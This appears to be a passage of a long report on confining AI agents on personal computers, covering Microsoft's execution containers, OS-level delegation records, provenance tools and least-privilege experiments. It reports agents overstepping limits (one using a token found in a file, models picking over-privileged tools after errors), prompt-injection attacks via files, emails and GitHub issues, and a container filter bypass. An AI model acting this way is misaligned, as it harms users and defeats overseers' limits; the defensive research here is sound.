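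The command starts only after its limits are in place. It gets a fresh set of environment variables, so it doesn't receive any keys stored in the agent's variables. MXC can tie firewall rules to the container's identity, so they don't affect Maya's other programs. On some versions of Windows, MXC grants access by temporarily adding the container to the access lists of Maya's files, and it has to remove those entries afterwards.

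For session isolation, MXC has Windows create a new user for the agent, shares the chosen folders with that user, starts a session and runs the program there. At the end, it stops the session and deletes the user. The agent never gets Maya's home folder, her personal settings, her login or the secrets that Windows encrypts for her account.

| | Process isolation | Session isolation |
|---|---|---|
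| Account | Maya's, with an added identity for the container | A separate agent account |
| Files | Folders listed in the policy | Folders shared with the agent account |
| Network | Limits set in the policy | Not among the things Microsoft says it separates |
| Clipboard | The policy can block it | A separate clipboard |
| Screen | The policy can block graphical access | A separate desktop |
| Keyboard and mouse | The policy can block simulated input | Separate input |
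| Intended use | Short commands, such as a coding agent's tests | Long jobs and agents that operate applications |

Copilot CLI, GitHub's coding agent for the terminal, uses process isolation. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* also reports support for OpenAI's Codex, but *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a set of personal notes, found no confirmation in MXC's documentation or code that Codex uses it on Windows. OpenClaw runs its Gateway with MXC, although Microsoft's announcement doesn't specify the type of isolation. Petri's *How Microsoft Execution Containers Define Boundaries for AI Agents* says this collaboration began informally, when OpenClaw's creator contacted Microsoft.

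The first version of session isolation supported only non-interactive sessions, so an agent could run programs but had no desktop to click on. By October, Clubic was describing session containers with their own graphical environment.

Of the two further types, one runs Linux tools in a container on Windows, and the other runs code in a micro-VM, a very small virtual machine whose boundary the processor enforces. Microsoft cited research on models escaping from sandboxes as a reason for adding micro-VMs, which were still experimental in October. MXC's default process isolation doesn't use virtualisation, although SC Media described all of MXC as backed by it.

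### A policy that stops a reasonable action

Microsoft's October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, explains the purpose of a policy using the example of a coding agent that has to update a website. The agent needs to read and change the website's code and run the tools that build and test it. It may also need to read the live server's configuration to understand how the site runs, but it doesn't need to change that configuration.

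Partway through, the agent might conclude that changing the server's configuration is the quickest way to finish. Microsoft accepts that this can be reasonable from the agent's point of view, but the change could break the live site and goes beyond what the developer meant to allow. With MXC, the policy makes the website's code readable and writable but the configuration read-only, so Windows blocks the agent from saving its change.

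The refusal doesn't depend on the agent's reasons, whereas Claude Code's automatic reviewer has to judge what the user wanted. The agent also can't loosen the policy.

Even in this example, the agent can ruin the website through the code it is allowed to edit, especially if the company publishes changes automatically. The policy also lets it read the server configuration, which often contains passwords. The agent could use one over the network, as Crane's agent did with a token it found in a file, so a read-only rule protects the server only if the policy also restricts where the agent can connect.

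Whoever writes the policy has to know the task. In Microsoft's example, that is a developer or a company administrator. At home, Maya knows what she wants, but the agent's developer writes the policy before she has asked for anything. One way around this is to let the user fill in part of the policy. In an example from Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows*, the programming service Replit builds a file-cleanup application that works on a folder the user selects. This suits tasks where the user can choose the right folder in advance.

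Developers can also watch an agent run to find out which permissions it needs. According to Clubic, MXC has a learning mode that blocks forbidden actions and records each attempt, and a permissive mode that records them but lets them through. The records are available only for process isolation on Windows. This method works well for a program that does the same thing every time, but an agent may act differently on the next run. If the agent used more access than it needed during recording, the policy can end up allowing that unnecessary access.

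### What home users get and what companies get

| Feature | Status | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Process and session isolation | Released in October 2026 | Users whose agent's developer has adopted them |
| Micro-VMs | Experimental in October 2026 | Developers |
| Agent workspace with consent for each agent | In preview in December 2025 | Windows Insiders |
| Separate cloud computers for agents | Released by June 2026 | Companies |
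| Administrators' own limits on process isolation | "Soon" in October 2026 | Companies |
| Sign-in system that tells agents from people | "Soon" in October 2026 | Companies |

Companies that manage their employees' computers through Microsoft will get much more control over agents than home users will. Microsoft plans to let administrators use Intune, its device management service, to set their own limits on an agent, whatever its developer allowed. It also plans to have Entra, its sign-in system, mark an agent's activity so that other services can distinguish it from the employee's. Agent 365, which went on sale in May 2026, gives administrators one place to find and supervise agents, starting with OpenClaw on Windows. A company can also run an agent on a Microsoft cloud PC instead of the employee's computer, and delete the cloud PC if something goes wrong.

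Some of these features may not have been available when they were announced. In June Microsoft wrote that companies "can use" Intune to require isolation, but in October Clubic still listed Intune's limits on process isolation as coming soon. On its developer site, Microsoft likewise writes that Entra "will help" tell agents from people.

Maya mostly depends on what each agent's developer has built. MXC includes a separate program that can start any command under a written policy, so a skilled user could confine an agent herself, but most people can't realistically write such a policy. Entra's marking is for companies, so a website that Maya signs in to at home has no new way to distinguish her clicks from her agent's.

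### The documents are in the six folders

An agent is useful mainly because it can work on the user's documents, most of which are in folders that Windows shares as a group. Suppose Maya asks an agent to sort her holiday photos. It needs access to Pictures, but if she grants it, the agent can also read and change her tax returns in Documents. She can't give it read-only access, and "Allow always" has no end date. This falls well short of Microsoft's own principles, which call for privileges that are "granular, specific and time bound".

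Including Downloads makes the grouping more dangerous. That folder often contains files from other people, and any of them could contain a prompt injection, which Microsoft warns can lead an agent to leak data or install malware. A single consent lets the agent access both a stranger's PDF and the private files that the PDF's author might want. The support page mentions no limit on where an agent in the workspace can send data.

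Because Windows treats the agent's account like another person's, Maya should be able to refuse access to the six folders and share only her invoice folder with the agent, as she would with Tom. But she would have to know about this option, and it takes more effort than answering the request that appears mid-task.

Microsoft (2023) offered similar isolation for ordinary applications and wrote that developers should not leave security decisions to users through "cryptic security prompts". The consent request for agents is easy to understand, but users often want to share only some of their files, such as photos, and Windows doesn't offer that option.

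### Agents that keep the user's account

An agent that a user starts in the ordinary way still has the permissions of her Windows account, as IlSoftware.it points out. Windows doesn't automatically move a program to another account because it contains a language model. The developer has to request a separate account or confine the agent in some other way. Otherwise malware can still use the agent the way it used agents in the Nx attack.

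Adopting MXC doesn't necessarily move the agent out of the user's account either. Microsoft describes a typical coding agent as running in the user's session, while its tool calls and the code it writes "can" run in containers. Developers may put the whole agent in a container, but a coding agent has to respond quickly and work with the programmer's own tools, so many will probably confine only its commands. The process that decides what goes into a container then keeps all the user's permissions, which is also the main weakness of Claude Code's sandbox.

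Local MCP servers, which Microsoft calls connectors, face stricter rules. To run contained, a connector must be a packaged and registered Windows program with a description of its tools. It then gets full separation, with its own identity, session and agent account. Many connectors are small scripts that somebody would have to repackage first. Developers, who are among the people most likely to run agents, can also relax the checks on their own machines while testing.

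Microsoft has a separate plan that could help limit agents running under the user's account. Phonandroid's *Windows 11 : Microsoft prépare un énorme changement* (2026) reported in February that Windows would begin to ask users before any application reached their files, camera or microphone, as phones do. Microsoft intended to introduce this gradually, for AI agents as well as other programs. It would cover agents without any work by their developers. However, if Windows grants these permissions to whole applications, it may have the same problem that macOS has with Terminal.

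### Do the containers hold?

During the preview, Microsoft warned developers not to treat any MXC profile as a security boundary. Microsoft has long recognised AppContainer as one, but even a sound isolation mechanism can be given a policy that allows too much. The preview's documentation described the default policies as overly permissive, and in June Microsoft's code repository listed blocking particular folders as not yet supported on Windows.

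Microsoft removed the warning on 6 October, the day before the general release. *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)* notes that none of the isolation methods changed when Microsoft removed it, although the developers had added support for blocked folders since the preview. The paper advises treating MXC as protection against accidents, but not yet as a barrier to a determined attacker.

Programmers on Hacker News were divided about the release. One had almost no confidence in the software and thought its documentation read as if a language model had written the code with orders to make it work at any cost. Others were alarmed by the size of the code, about 350,000 lines, though a defender answered that at least half of those were comments and tests. The defender also argued that isolation is hard to set up correctly on each operating system, so most developers are better off with a shared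 tool than with their own attempts. One commenter claimed to have escaped from a container but produced no evidence when asked.

Holmwood found a more specific problem in the June code for session isolation. When a program shared a folder with an agent, Windows extended the permission to everything inside it, so sharing a whole drive would have exposed all its contents. Microsoft's developers added an emergency filter that drops requests for drives, the Windows folder and a few other locations. They acknowledge in code comments that an alternative spelling of a folder's name could get past the filter, and that the proper fix belongs in Windows. Holmwood also could not determine exactly what the agent's account was allowed to do, because an unreleased part of Windows set the account's privileges.

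Windows Central's *New Microsoft guidance warns that “trusted” AI agents carry serious security* criticizes the whole approach. It questions why Microsoft is building agents more deeply into Windows while its head of security, Hayete Gallot, writes that frontier models "cannot be trusted". It also questions using more AI as part of the answer, in the form of "Guardian Agents" that check other agents' actions before they happen. Microsoft would reply that this distrust is the reason for containers. Its October announcement says that "an agent cannot be its own security authority", and rejects both giving agents free rein and banning them. That is a good argument for enforcing limits outside the model, but it doesn't show that these particular limits work.

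No independent test of the isolation appears to exist. Holmwood's study, the most detailed outside account, describes how Microsoft built it, "not whether it holds". A useful test would give agents ordinary tasks with hostile files among the documents and count leaks, damaged files and failed tasks with and without the containers. Much of the protection for users' documents also depends on how people answer the consent request for the six folders, and nobody seems to have published a study of their answers.

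### What the log leaves out

Suppose the containers work as intended and Maya's agent has its own account. A contract goes missing from Documents, and the log shows that the agent's account deleted it. Maya then knows that neither she nor Tom deleted the file, which program to stop, and which permissions to withdraw.

The entry would look the same whether she had asked the agent to remove expired contracts, the agent had misread a date, or it had followed an instruction in a PDF in Downloads to delete the file. The entry also wouldn't show that she had chosen "Allow always" a month earlier so that the agent could sort her photos. Windows records that this account may change files in the folder, but not what she wanted done there.

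Session isolation can make the log harder to interpret. In the version Holmwood examined, Windows chose a name for each new agent account, and MXC deleted the account after the run. Someone reading the log a week later may find an action by an account that no longer exists. They would need another record to learn which agent used the account and who the agent was working for.

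## A proposal to record whom an agent acts for

A Windows log can show that an agent's account deleted a contract, but not whether the agent was working for Maya or Tom. *Delegation as an OS Primitive*, a 2026 essay on Attahri's website, argues that the operating system should record this. A primitive is a basic facility that an operating system offers to every program, such as files or processes. The essay warns against agents that run "with full user permissions forever". It proposes a record that identifies the agent, the person it acts for and the limits that person set.

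### Several actors on one computer

*From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers*, a proposal published on 20 December 2025, treats a computer with personal agents as a multi-user system, as the essay does. It notes that people rarely share all their privileges even with other people they trust. Some systems researchers now take a similar view. *System Infrastructure for the Agent Era* (Fu, 2026), an account of a workshop on operating systems for agents, explains that the field long treated AI as heavy computation to speed up, but that agents have begun to use computer systems as a "user" would.

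Unlike a game or a browser, an agent acts in the user's name. It sends mail and pays bills, so the recipients may need to know whose wishes it was carrying out. Tighter isolation would limit the damage an agent can do but wouldn't supply that information. According to *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026), Linux has nowhere to record it, because Linux identifies users and processes but has no built-in concept of "delegation for a specific goal".

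### Why the existing accounts don't fit

The essay rejects three ways of running an agent on today's systems: as the user, as a service account, and as an unrelated user.

An agent that runs as Alice is impersonating her. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, compares this to a night club that admits each member by a secret code. If a member gives a friend her code, the club can't tell which of them came in, and she can't shut the friend out without changing her own code. Bucci and colleagues count sharing as delegation only if the owner can withdraw the recipient's access separately and trace its use to the recipient.

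A service account belongs to a program, such as a web server or a backup tool. Running an agent under one lets the computer distinguish the agent from Alice, but the account must hold every permission the agent needs for all its users. If Alice and Tom share a payment agent that runs this way, it can pay from either person's bank account. It could then become a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, and spend Alice's money on a request from Tom.

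The remaining option is to treat the agent as another person, much as Windows does with its agent accounts. Alice can then share particular files with it and see what it did. But the system treats the agent as a separate user with access to her files, and doesn't connect that access to any request she made. Bucci and colleagues describe a similar gap when people share files on Linux. A file's owner gives a third person access at a colleague's request, and the log records the owner's change to the access list but not the colleague's request. If the third person misuses the file, the owner may not know whom to hold responsible.

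### The five parts, and an invoice

The proposed record has five parts.

| Part | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Actor | The agent that is acting |
| Delegator | The person whose authority it is using |
| Scope | Which actions it may take, on what, and for how long |
| Confirmation state | Whether this action needs the delegator's approval, and whether she has given it |
| Provenance | Where the request and its data came from |

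In the essay's example, Alice's mail agent finds an invoice and passes it to a payment agent. Suppose the invoice is a plumber's bill for €240, and Alice has told the payment agent to prepare household payments of up to €500 but to ask her before sending any money. The records might look like this.

| | Mail agent reads the invoice | Payment agent prepares the payment | Payment agent pays |
|---|---|---|---|
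| Actor | Mail agent | Payment agent | Payment agent |
| Delegator | Alice | Alice | Alice |
| Scope | Read the inbox and pass on invoices | Prepare household payments up to €500, this month | Pay the plumber €240, once |
| Confirmation state | Not needed | Waiting for Alice | Approved by Alice |
| Provenance | Alice's standing instruction and the plumber's email | The plumber's invoice, passed on by the mail agent | The same invoice, plus Alice's approval |

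If both agents ran as Alice or as services, most of this information would be missing.

| What Alice might want to know | Both agents run as Alice | Both run as services | With the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which program paid | No separate actor | The payment service | The payment agent |
| On whose behalf | Alice, as if she had paid in person | Unknown | Alice |
| What led to the payment | Unknown | Perhaps a request from the mail service | An invoice in the plumber's email |
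| Whether she approved it | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |

Many applications keep their own logs of these facts. But an agent may be able to alter a log stored under its own account, and the payment agent's developer can't rely on every mail agent to keep a log in the same format. A record kept by the operating system would be outside the agents' control, and both the mail agent and the payment agent could read it.

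Other designs have similar records. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) adds a budget, an expiry date and a link to the delegation each record derives from. An agent that delegates part of its job can't give the next agent a wider scope or later expiry date than its own, or a larger budget than it has left. *Artificial Id* (2026) considers agents that run continuously and choose their next task themselves, as OpenClaw can. It argues that an agent's having a user's credential is not enough evidence that the user authorised a particular action. It therefore proposes also recording which credential or tool the agent used and what changed as a result, but not the model's private reasoning.

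### The intersection rule

An operating system that records both the actor and the delegator can limit the agent to the actions that both are allowed to take, which are the intersection (∩) of their permissions.

Red Hat, a software company, applied this rule in a working demonstration on OpenShift, its platform for running programs on groups of servers. A user called Bob may read documents from the Finance and Admin departments. An agent that writes summaries may read those from Finance and Engineering. When Bob uses the agent, it may read only what both can:

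{Finance, Admin} ∩ {Finance, Engineering} = {Finance}

Bob can open three of the demonstration's five documents himself, including one that is open to everybody, but only two through the agent. Even an agent with access to every department can't show him the personnel guidelines, because he has no right to read them. The system also refuses any request from an agent that isn't acting for a user. An assistant that checks the mail at three in the morning would need a standing delegation to count as acting for one.

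*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a design for an operating system for agents, applies the same rule to limits from the developer, the operator and the current situation. If the system instead allowed anything that at least one party permitted, the most lenient party would decide for everyone.

Red Hat extends the rule to chains, so that each agent in a chain can only reduce what the next may do. That suits an agent that asks another for a second opinion on the same document, but it would prevent Alice's payment. Suppose her mail agent may only read mail and her payment agent may only pay bills. Alice may do both, but no permission belongs to all three:

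{read mail, pay bills} ∩ {read mail} ∩ {pay bills} = ∅

The symbol ∅ means that nothing is left. Alice can solve this safely by delegating payment directly to the payment agent and having the mail agent supply only the invoice. Giving the mail agent permission to pay would also work, but it is riskier because that agent reads whatever strangers send. The table of records above therefore lists Alice as the delegator at every step, and the mail agent under provenance when the payment agent acts. An operating system that uses the rule has to distinguish an agent that passes on data from one that passes on authority.

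The mail agent still has some authority over Alice's money. It can't pay anyone, but it can hand over an invoice that leads to a payment. The €500 limit and Alice's approval restrict the damage this can do.

### Would an ordinary account be enough?

The December 2025 "agent-as-user" proposal would need no new kind of record. Each agent would get its own account and home folder, and the user would give it access to other files when a task required them. The agent would never have administrator rights or belong to groups that confer them. All its network traffic would go through a proxy that allowed only listed destinations, and the system would limit its use of the processor, memory, disk and network. Unix and Linux already have mechanisms for all of this.

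The proposal also asks developers to give agents a separate interface to their applications, instead of letting them operate the screen. Suppose Maya wants an agent to draft an email but not send it. An agent that can click anywhere in the mail program can click "Send". An agent limited to an interface with no command for sending can't send the draft through that program, even if it tries. A privileged program called a broker would collect the commands that applications offer and pass the agent's requests to them. Developers would need to do some work to support this, but they wouldn't have to rewrite their applications completely.

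People can already give an agent its own account. A small Linux tool, *agent-as-unix-user*, creates the account, gives it read-only or full access to chosen folders, and can undo the changes. *Sandbox Coding Agents with a Separate User Account* (2026) describes how a programmer moved Claude Code and other agents out of a personal account, mainly to keep them from finding local credentials.

For one coding agent on Maya's own computer, a separate account with file permissions would provide most of the benefit. The account identifies the actor, the permissions cover part of the scope, and the delegator is almost certainly Maya. The rest of the record becomes more useful when an agent serves several people, when agents pass work to one another, or when they act on text from outsiders. A proxy can allow connections to Alice's bank, but it can't normally limit the payment agent to one €240 payment.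 Accounts also suit long-term users, whereas Bucci and colleagues expect systems to run hundreds of agents, some for only seconds. Many would be gone before anybody looked for them in a log.

### What seL4 and Plan 9 already provide

Research systems have long offered better ways to limit programs than giving them a user's permissions. One example is seL4, a very small kernel. A kernel is the core part of an operating system and controls what other programs can reach. As *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out, seL4 shows that researchers can rigorously prove a kernel's isolation and access control. seL4 uses capabilities, the unforgeable tokens that Hardy preferred for the compiler at Tymshare. A program that holds a capability can give another program a copy with fewer rights, and the system can later cancel that copy and any made from it.

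Plan 9, an operating system from Bell Labs, gives each process its own namespace, the set of names it can use to find files and devices. If a mail agent's namespace contains only a mailbox, the agent can't open Alice's photos because none of its names leads to them. Bubblewrap does something similar for coding agents on Linux.

The essay finds that neither system records delegation as it uses the term. A capability proves that a program may do something, but not on whose behalf. The proposal for delegated subjects in capOS, a small operating system based on capabilities, illustrates the difference. capOS's completed design identifies the session that uses a capability, but its developers left acting on behalf of somebody else for later work. *Quine* (2026) argues that agents need Plan 9's namespaces, but that these are insufficient for another reason. It proposes giving each agent a view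 of the computer organised around its task, so that an agent fixing a bug and one planning a project would see different things on the same machine.

A supporter of capabilities could answer that the essay underrates them. In seL4, whoever issues certain capabilities can mark each copy with a number, which the program receiving a request can see. A payment program could use one number for Alice's delegation and another for Tom's, and look up the details in a table. The five-part record could therefore be added to a capability system instead of replacing it. However, few people run seL4 on a personal computer. Linux's AppArmor security module was also meant to let a program delegate part of its authority, but AppArmor's developers still described the feature as unfinished in December 2023.

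Zhao and colleagues also argue that an agent could leak a secret through a series of steps that are each allowed. For example, it might read a company's internal data, summarise it with a model and publish a report. Their proposed system would require a list of inputs, outputs, network destinations and human approval points before an agent starts. It would then give the agent only the functions on that list and track how information moves between them.

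### Delegation has to be easy

Marc Stiegler and Alan Karp, who worked together on Polaris, have a broader standard for any such system. Stiegler lists seven features of sharing in the physical world that computers support poorly. There, people can delegate without delay, give only part of what they have, pass on what they received, combine things from several sources, take back what they gave, know who is responsible, and do all this across organisations. Bucci and colleagues, whose draft Karp edited, use the list as their test for delegation between agents.

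Karp's *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* explains what happens when a system makes delegation difficult. Suppose Maya may read and change a database but may not pass on either permission. She wants to use a program that she only half trusts and that only needs to read the database. Because she can't give it the read permission alone, she might give it her own credential. The rule against delegation was meant to limit access, but the program can now change the database, and the log can't distinguish its actions from hers.

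Karp would replace the ban with a request not to delegate, ask people to give a reason when they delegate anyway, and learn from the exceptions. Zou and colleagues' design is stricter. The kernel checks that an agent gives another agent only some of its own rights, limits the length of the delegation chain, and cancels every later delegation when somebody cancels the first. Karp objects to the kind of rule that limits the chain's length. There is a reason for the caution in *AgentKernel*, though, because *Overlaying Governance* (2026) finds that onward delegation makes it harder to track who gave whom permission, and on what conditions.

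Karp's argument rests on long experience of how people behave at work. It may apply even more strongly to agents, which readily use another credential when theirs doesn't work. Crane's agent had no token for deleting a volume, so it used one it found in a file. If agents could easily request a narrow, temporary permission, they might still not do so, but they would have one less reason to look for a broad one.

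The essay's record meets some of Stiegler's requirements better than others. It can express a partial delegation and show who was responsible. The software that creates and checks the record determines whether delegation is quick and easy to withdraw, and sharing across organisations requires other companies to accept the record.

### Recording an action and preventing it

Even a perfect record of a mistaken payment doesn't reverse it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, says that records of identity and delegation help a system decide what to allow, but the services that carry out the actions have to enforce the decision. No published prototype appears to combine all five parts of the essay's record, but several include some of them.

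*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a Linux tool that records provenance. On the user's computer, the tool reads the messages between an agent and its model before they are encrypted, and gives each new prompt a number. The kernel then attaches that number to the processes the agent starts and the files it writes. Any other program that later opens one of those files receives the number too.

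In one test, a malicious request led Claude Code to set up an hourly job that opened a connection to an attacker. The system's scheduler started the job, so a monitor that followed only the agent's processes would have missed it. AgentLoupe traced the connection to the original prompt. In another test, one session wrote a malicious instruction into a project file and a later session followed it, and the tool linked the two. Tasks took 4.5% to 8% longer with AgentLoupe running. These were only two cases, and Bao and colleagues didn't measure how often the tool makes a false link or misses a real one. AgentLoupe also doesn't block anything or record who delegated the task.

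*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tracks files and processes in a similar way, with an overhead of 0.2% to 3.5%, and deliberately does not try to infer what the user intended. *Right to History* (2026) describes PunkGo, which keeps a tamper-evident log of agents' actions on personal hardware. PunkGo runs outside the kernel so that it can work on different operating systems.

The team that built Agent-Warden also built a prototype that enforces limits, described in *ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026). A model suggests how an agent may use each file on a list, but a person makes the final choice. The person can allow access, deny it, or allow local use only, which lets the agent read the file but blocks it from using the network afterwards. The system holds the agent's process until the kernel has installed these choices. If the agent copies the contents of a local-use-only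 file into a second file, any program that reads the copy also loses network access.

ContractWarden passed all 570 runs of 19 tests, which included attempts to get around its limits through renamed files, links and connections that were already open. The researchers wrote the tests to match the threats they had designed for, so the results don't show how the system would fare against an attacker who tried something else. Benchmarks that mainly opened and read files took about 12% to 13% longer in a virtual machine and 36% to 62% longer on a physical one. Ordinary agent work would probably slow down less, because agents spend much of their time waiting for a model.

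The network rule may be too strict for many personal agents. The prototype can't allow some destinations and block others, so an agent that reads a protected file could lose contact with the cloud model that runs it. The prototype also can't protect a file that the person forgot to list or wrongly marked as safe.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) enforces limits on delegation in software that sits between an agent and the computer. When an agent starts another, it can pass on its own permissions or narrower ones, but not wider ones. The system keeps detailed records of each action, but these records never authorise later actions. In the main evaluation, all 33 tasks finished safely, and Zhang counted no unauthorised effects and no wrongful refusals. Agent libOS controls only actions that pass through it, and Zhang doesn't claim that it isolates programs as strongly as a kernel can.

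Getting such a system into a mainstream kernel may be difficult. Lindsey (2026), in a thread about Rust code on a Linux mailing list, described work on a security module that would track each agent's identity in its process's credentials. Ojeda (2026) replied that the submitted code appeared to be heavily machine-written, with little sign of review, and didn't follow the kernel's usual conventions.

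### Turning a wish into a scope

Bucci and colleagues give the example of a user who wants an agent to avoid late fees by paying each bill the day before it is due. The agent needs permission to move money, but if it can make any transfer, it could also put the money into a risky investment. A narrower scope might allow payments only to companies the user has paid before, only for the amount on the bill, and only on the right day. It would block a legitimate payment to a new plumber and still allow payment of an incorrect bill.

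*Overlaying Governance* adds that software has no general way to check whether one delegation is narrower than another for every kind of action. A limit of €200 is clearly narrower than one of €500, but whether "answer routine mail" is narrower than "manage appointments" depends on what the words mean, which a kernel is poorly placed to decide. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents' actions, concludes that kernel-level checks can forbid fixed actions but can't judge whether an action fits what the user wanted.

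An incomplete scope can still prevent much harm. If Alice limits payments to €500, no single mistake can empty her account, even if the limit does little to identify which bills she wants to pay. Researchers have also begun testing whether software can work out a suitable scope from a user's request, which would save Alice from writing every limit herself.

### What the bank has to check

When the payment agent contacts Alice's bank, the kernel can detect that a process has opened a connection and sent data. Because the data is encrypted, the kernel can't normally determine whether it requests a payment of €240 to the plumber or €2,400 to a thief. Even if it could, it couldn't control what the bank did next.

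The request therefore has to include a record of the delegation that the bank can check. *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation*, a position paper by South, Marro and colleagues (2025), proposes extending OAuth, which many websites already use to let one service act for a user in another, and OpenID Connect, which many use to sign people in. The user would issue a signed credential for a particular agent. A service could then verify that it was dealing with an agent, which person the agent represented, and what that person had allowed. The service could also enforce a spending limit itself. Red Hat's demonstration uses tokens that list each agent in the chain and the user who started it.

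This works only with services that accept such credentials. Bucci and colleagues expect many older services to go on recognising only ordinary user accounts, and if an agent signs in to one of them as Alice, the service can't distinguish its actions from hers. Karp suggests putting a separate, trusted program that isn't an AI between agents and the services they use. It would hold Alice's bank credential, check the amount and recipient of each payment, and make the payment itself. Neither the kernel nor the bank can do this checking. The agent would never receive the credential, so it couldn't leak it or use it for something else.

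### A forged invoice under a valid delegation

Suppose a criminal sends Alice a copy of the plumber's invoice with a different account number. The mail agent passes it on, as she asked. The payment agent prepares a payment of €240, which is within its limit, and Alice approves it. The money goes to the criminal, even though every part of the record is accurate. The criminal could achieve the same result by hiding instructions in an email that direct the mail agent to replace the account number on a genuine invoice.

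Zou and colleagues explain that ordinary system checks miss such attacks because an instruction hidden in a tool's output is well-formed data, and an agent can follow it using only permitted operations. The delegation specifies whether the agent may pay a bill for Alice, but not whether this bill is genuine.

Tracking provenance is a partial answer, because the system can then apply stricter rules to requests that depend on outsiders' text. *OAMAC* (2026) proposes a similar approach for Linux that would take into account where a program's execution began, so that a command shell opened at the keyboard could have more rights than one opened over the network. Agent libOS labels data by how far the system trusts it and can require a minimum trust level for an action. But a plumber's genuine invoice also comes from outside, so a rule that refused payments based on outsiders' text would block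 it too. And once a model has read an email, software can't easily tell which parts of its output the email influenced.

Alice's approval could help if the prompt showed the account number and its source, and she read it carefully. In Agent libOS, a person's approval to send sensitive data covers only the exact content and recipient, and the agent can use it only once. The same rule for payments would stop an agent from changing the account number after Alice had agreed, but it wouldn't help if the number was already wrong when she saw it. To catch that error, the payment program could compare the number with the one on the plumber's last invoice and prompt Alice to phone the plumber if they differed.

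## Experiments that fit an agent's permissions to its task

Alice limited her payment agent by writing a scope for it. Few people will do that for every request, so researchers are testing software that works out an agent's permissions from the task. They have also measured how often agents that have a choice use more authority than they need.

### How often agents choose the broader tool

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 scenarios for *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, each with one task and six simulated tools. Every tool could complete the task, but three had more authority than it required, such as administrator rights or access to unrelated data. For example, an agent answering a question about the user's calendar might pick a tool that only reads the calendar or one that can also open emails and files.

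Ordinary tools could fail at first with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The researchers counted a scenario as over-privileged if the agent used a broad tool before trying all the ordinary ones. Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. The small open model Qwen3-8B reached 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

GPT-5.2 made most of these choices after errors. It picked a broad tool straight away in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two. Crane's agent reacted similarly to a credential error, by looking for another credential.

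General safety training did not reliably reduce over-privileged choices. One method made a Qwen model refuse far more harmful requests, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at choosing narrower tools lowered Qwen3-8B's rate to 27%.

Every scenario offered three unnecessary broad tools, so these percentages don't show how often agents overreach in daily use. But the problem also exists in software people can install. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 real agent skills and found that 6,590 of them, almost one in ten, were over-privileged. Constraining those skills led to 89% fewer actions that went beyond the user's task, and legitimate tasks still worked.

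### What one GitHub token allows

An agent can only use tools that its credentials cover, but people often give it broad credentials. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub through an older type of token, which lets it call roughly 40 tools on any repository the user can access. Of these tools, 16 can make changes. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs only two read-only tools and access to that repository.

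The excess matters because anyone can write an issue in a public repository. In one reported attack, a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read the user's private repositories and publish what it found. A newer type of token, limited to reading one repository, would have prevented this. But the user would need a different token if her next task were to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and another if the task after that involved a different repository.

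### Computing permissions from a role, a policy and the task text

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested a system that sets an agent's permissions before each task begins. The agent gets a permission only if three separate checks allow it.

| Check | What it uses | Result in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Role ceiling | A fixed list for each department | Reading the database, making web requests and several other permissions |
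| Task classifier | A small language model's reading of the request | Making web requests |
| Prohibitions | Company rules against certain combinations | Nothing to remove |
| Final permissions | What all three allow | Making web requests |

Noyan's data consisted of 600 invented tasks at a fictional company with six departments. Each task had a label listing which of 15 permissions it needed. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100. Each permission had a weight from 1 to 3 according to its risk, and the 15 weights added up to 31. Noyan compared each system with an agent that always holds all 15 permissions.

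| System | Risk-weighted permissions removed | Tasks that lacked a needed permission |
|---|---|---|
| Role ceiling alone | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier alone | 84.2% | 21% |
| Role ceiling and classifier | 84.4% | 23% |
| All three checks | 84.4% | 23% |

The 84.4% counts every permission removed, including those the task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100% and complete no tasks. The permissions left to each agent are a better sign of the classifier's precision. Their average weight was about 4.9, of which only about 0.5 was unnecessary.

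But almost a quarter of legitimate tasks would have failed or required another request for permission. Before the experiment, Noyan had set a standard for practical use that included keeping this figure below 10%, and none of the settings met that standard. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger model, withheld a needed permission from only 11% of tasks but granted an unnecessary one to 42%.

The experiment does not show how many attacks the system would block, because every task was legitimate and no agent carried any of them out. Noyan calculated that if an attacker got past the classifier, the prohibitions would remove 11.5% to 13.6% of the risk-weighted permissions in three departments, but would also break 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. For example, without the classifier, the agent that needs to open the status page holds every permission on the security department's list,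 including database access. A rule against combining database access with web requests then removes the web requests, so the agent can't open the page, even though it doesn't need the database. Noyan suggests applying such rules only when an agent tries to use both permissions, but has not tested this.

Noyan also acknowledges that the test set was small and that one person derived the rules. The same departments appeared in training and testing, so the classifier may have memorised what each department usually does. Some errors came from the list of permissions. The permission "read the database" covers both harmless and sensitive records, so even a perfect classifier could not separate them.

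Maya would benefit less from this design at home. She has no department, and her role ceiling would have to include nearly everything she does on her computer. The classifier would therefore have to set almost all the limits on the agent's permissions, based on requests that are less orderly than a company's.

### Vague requests and hostile text

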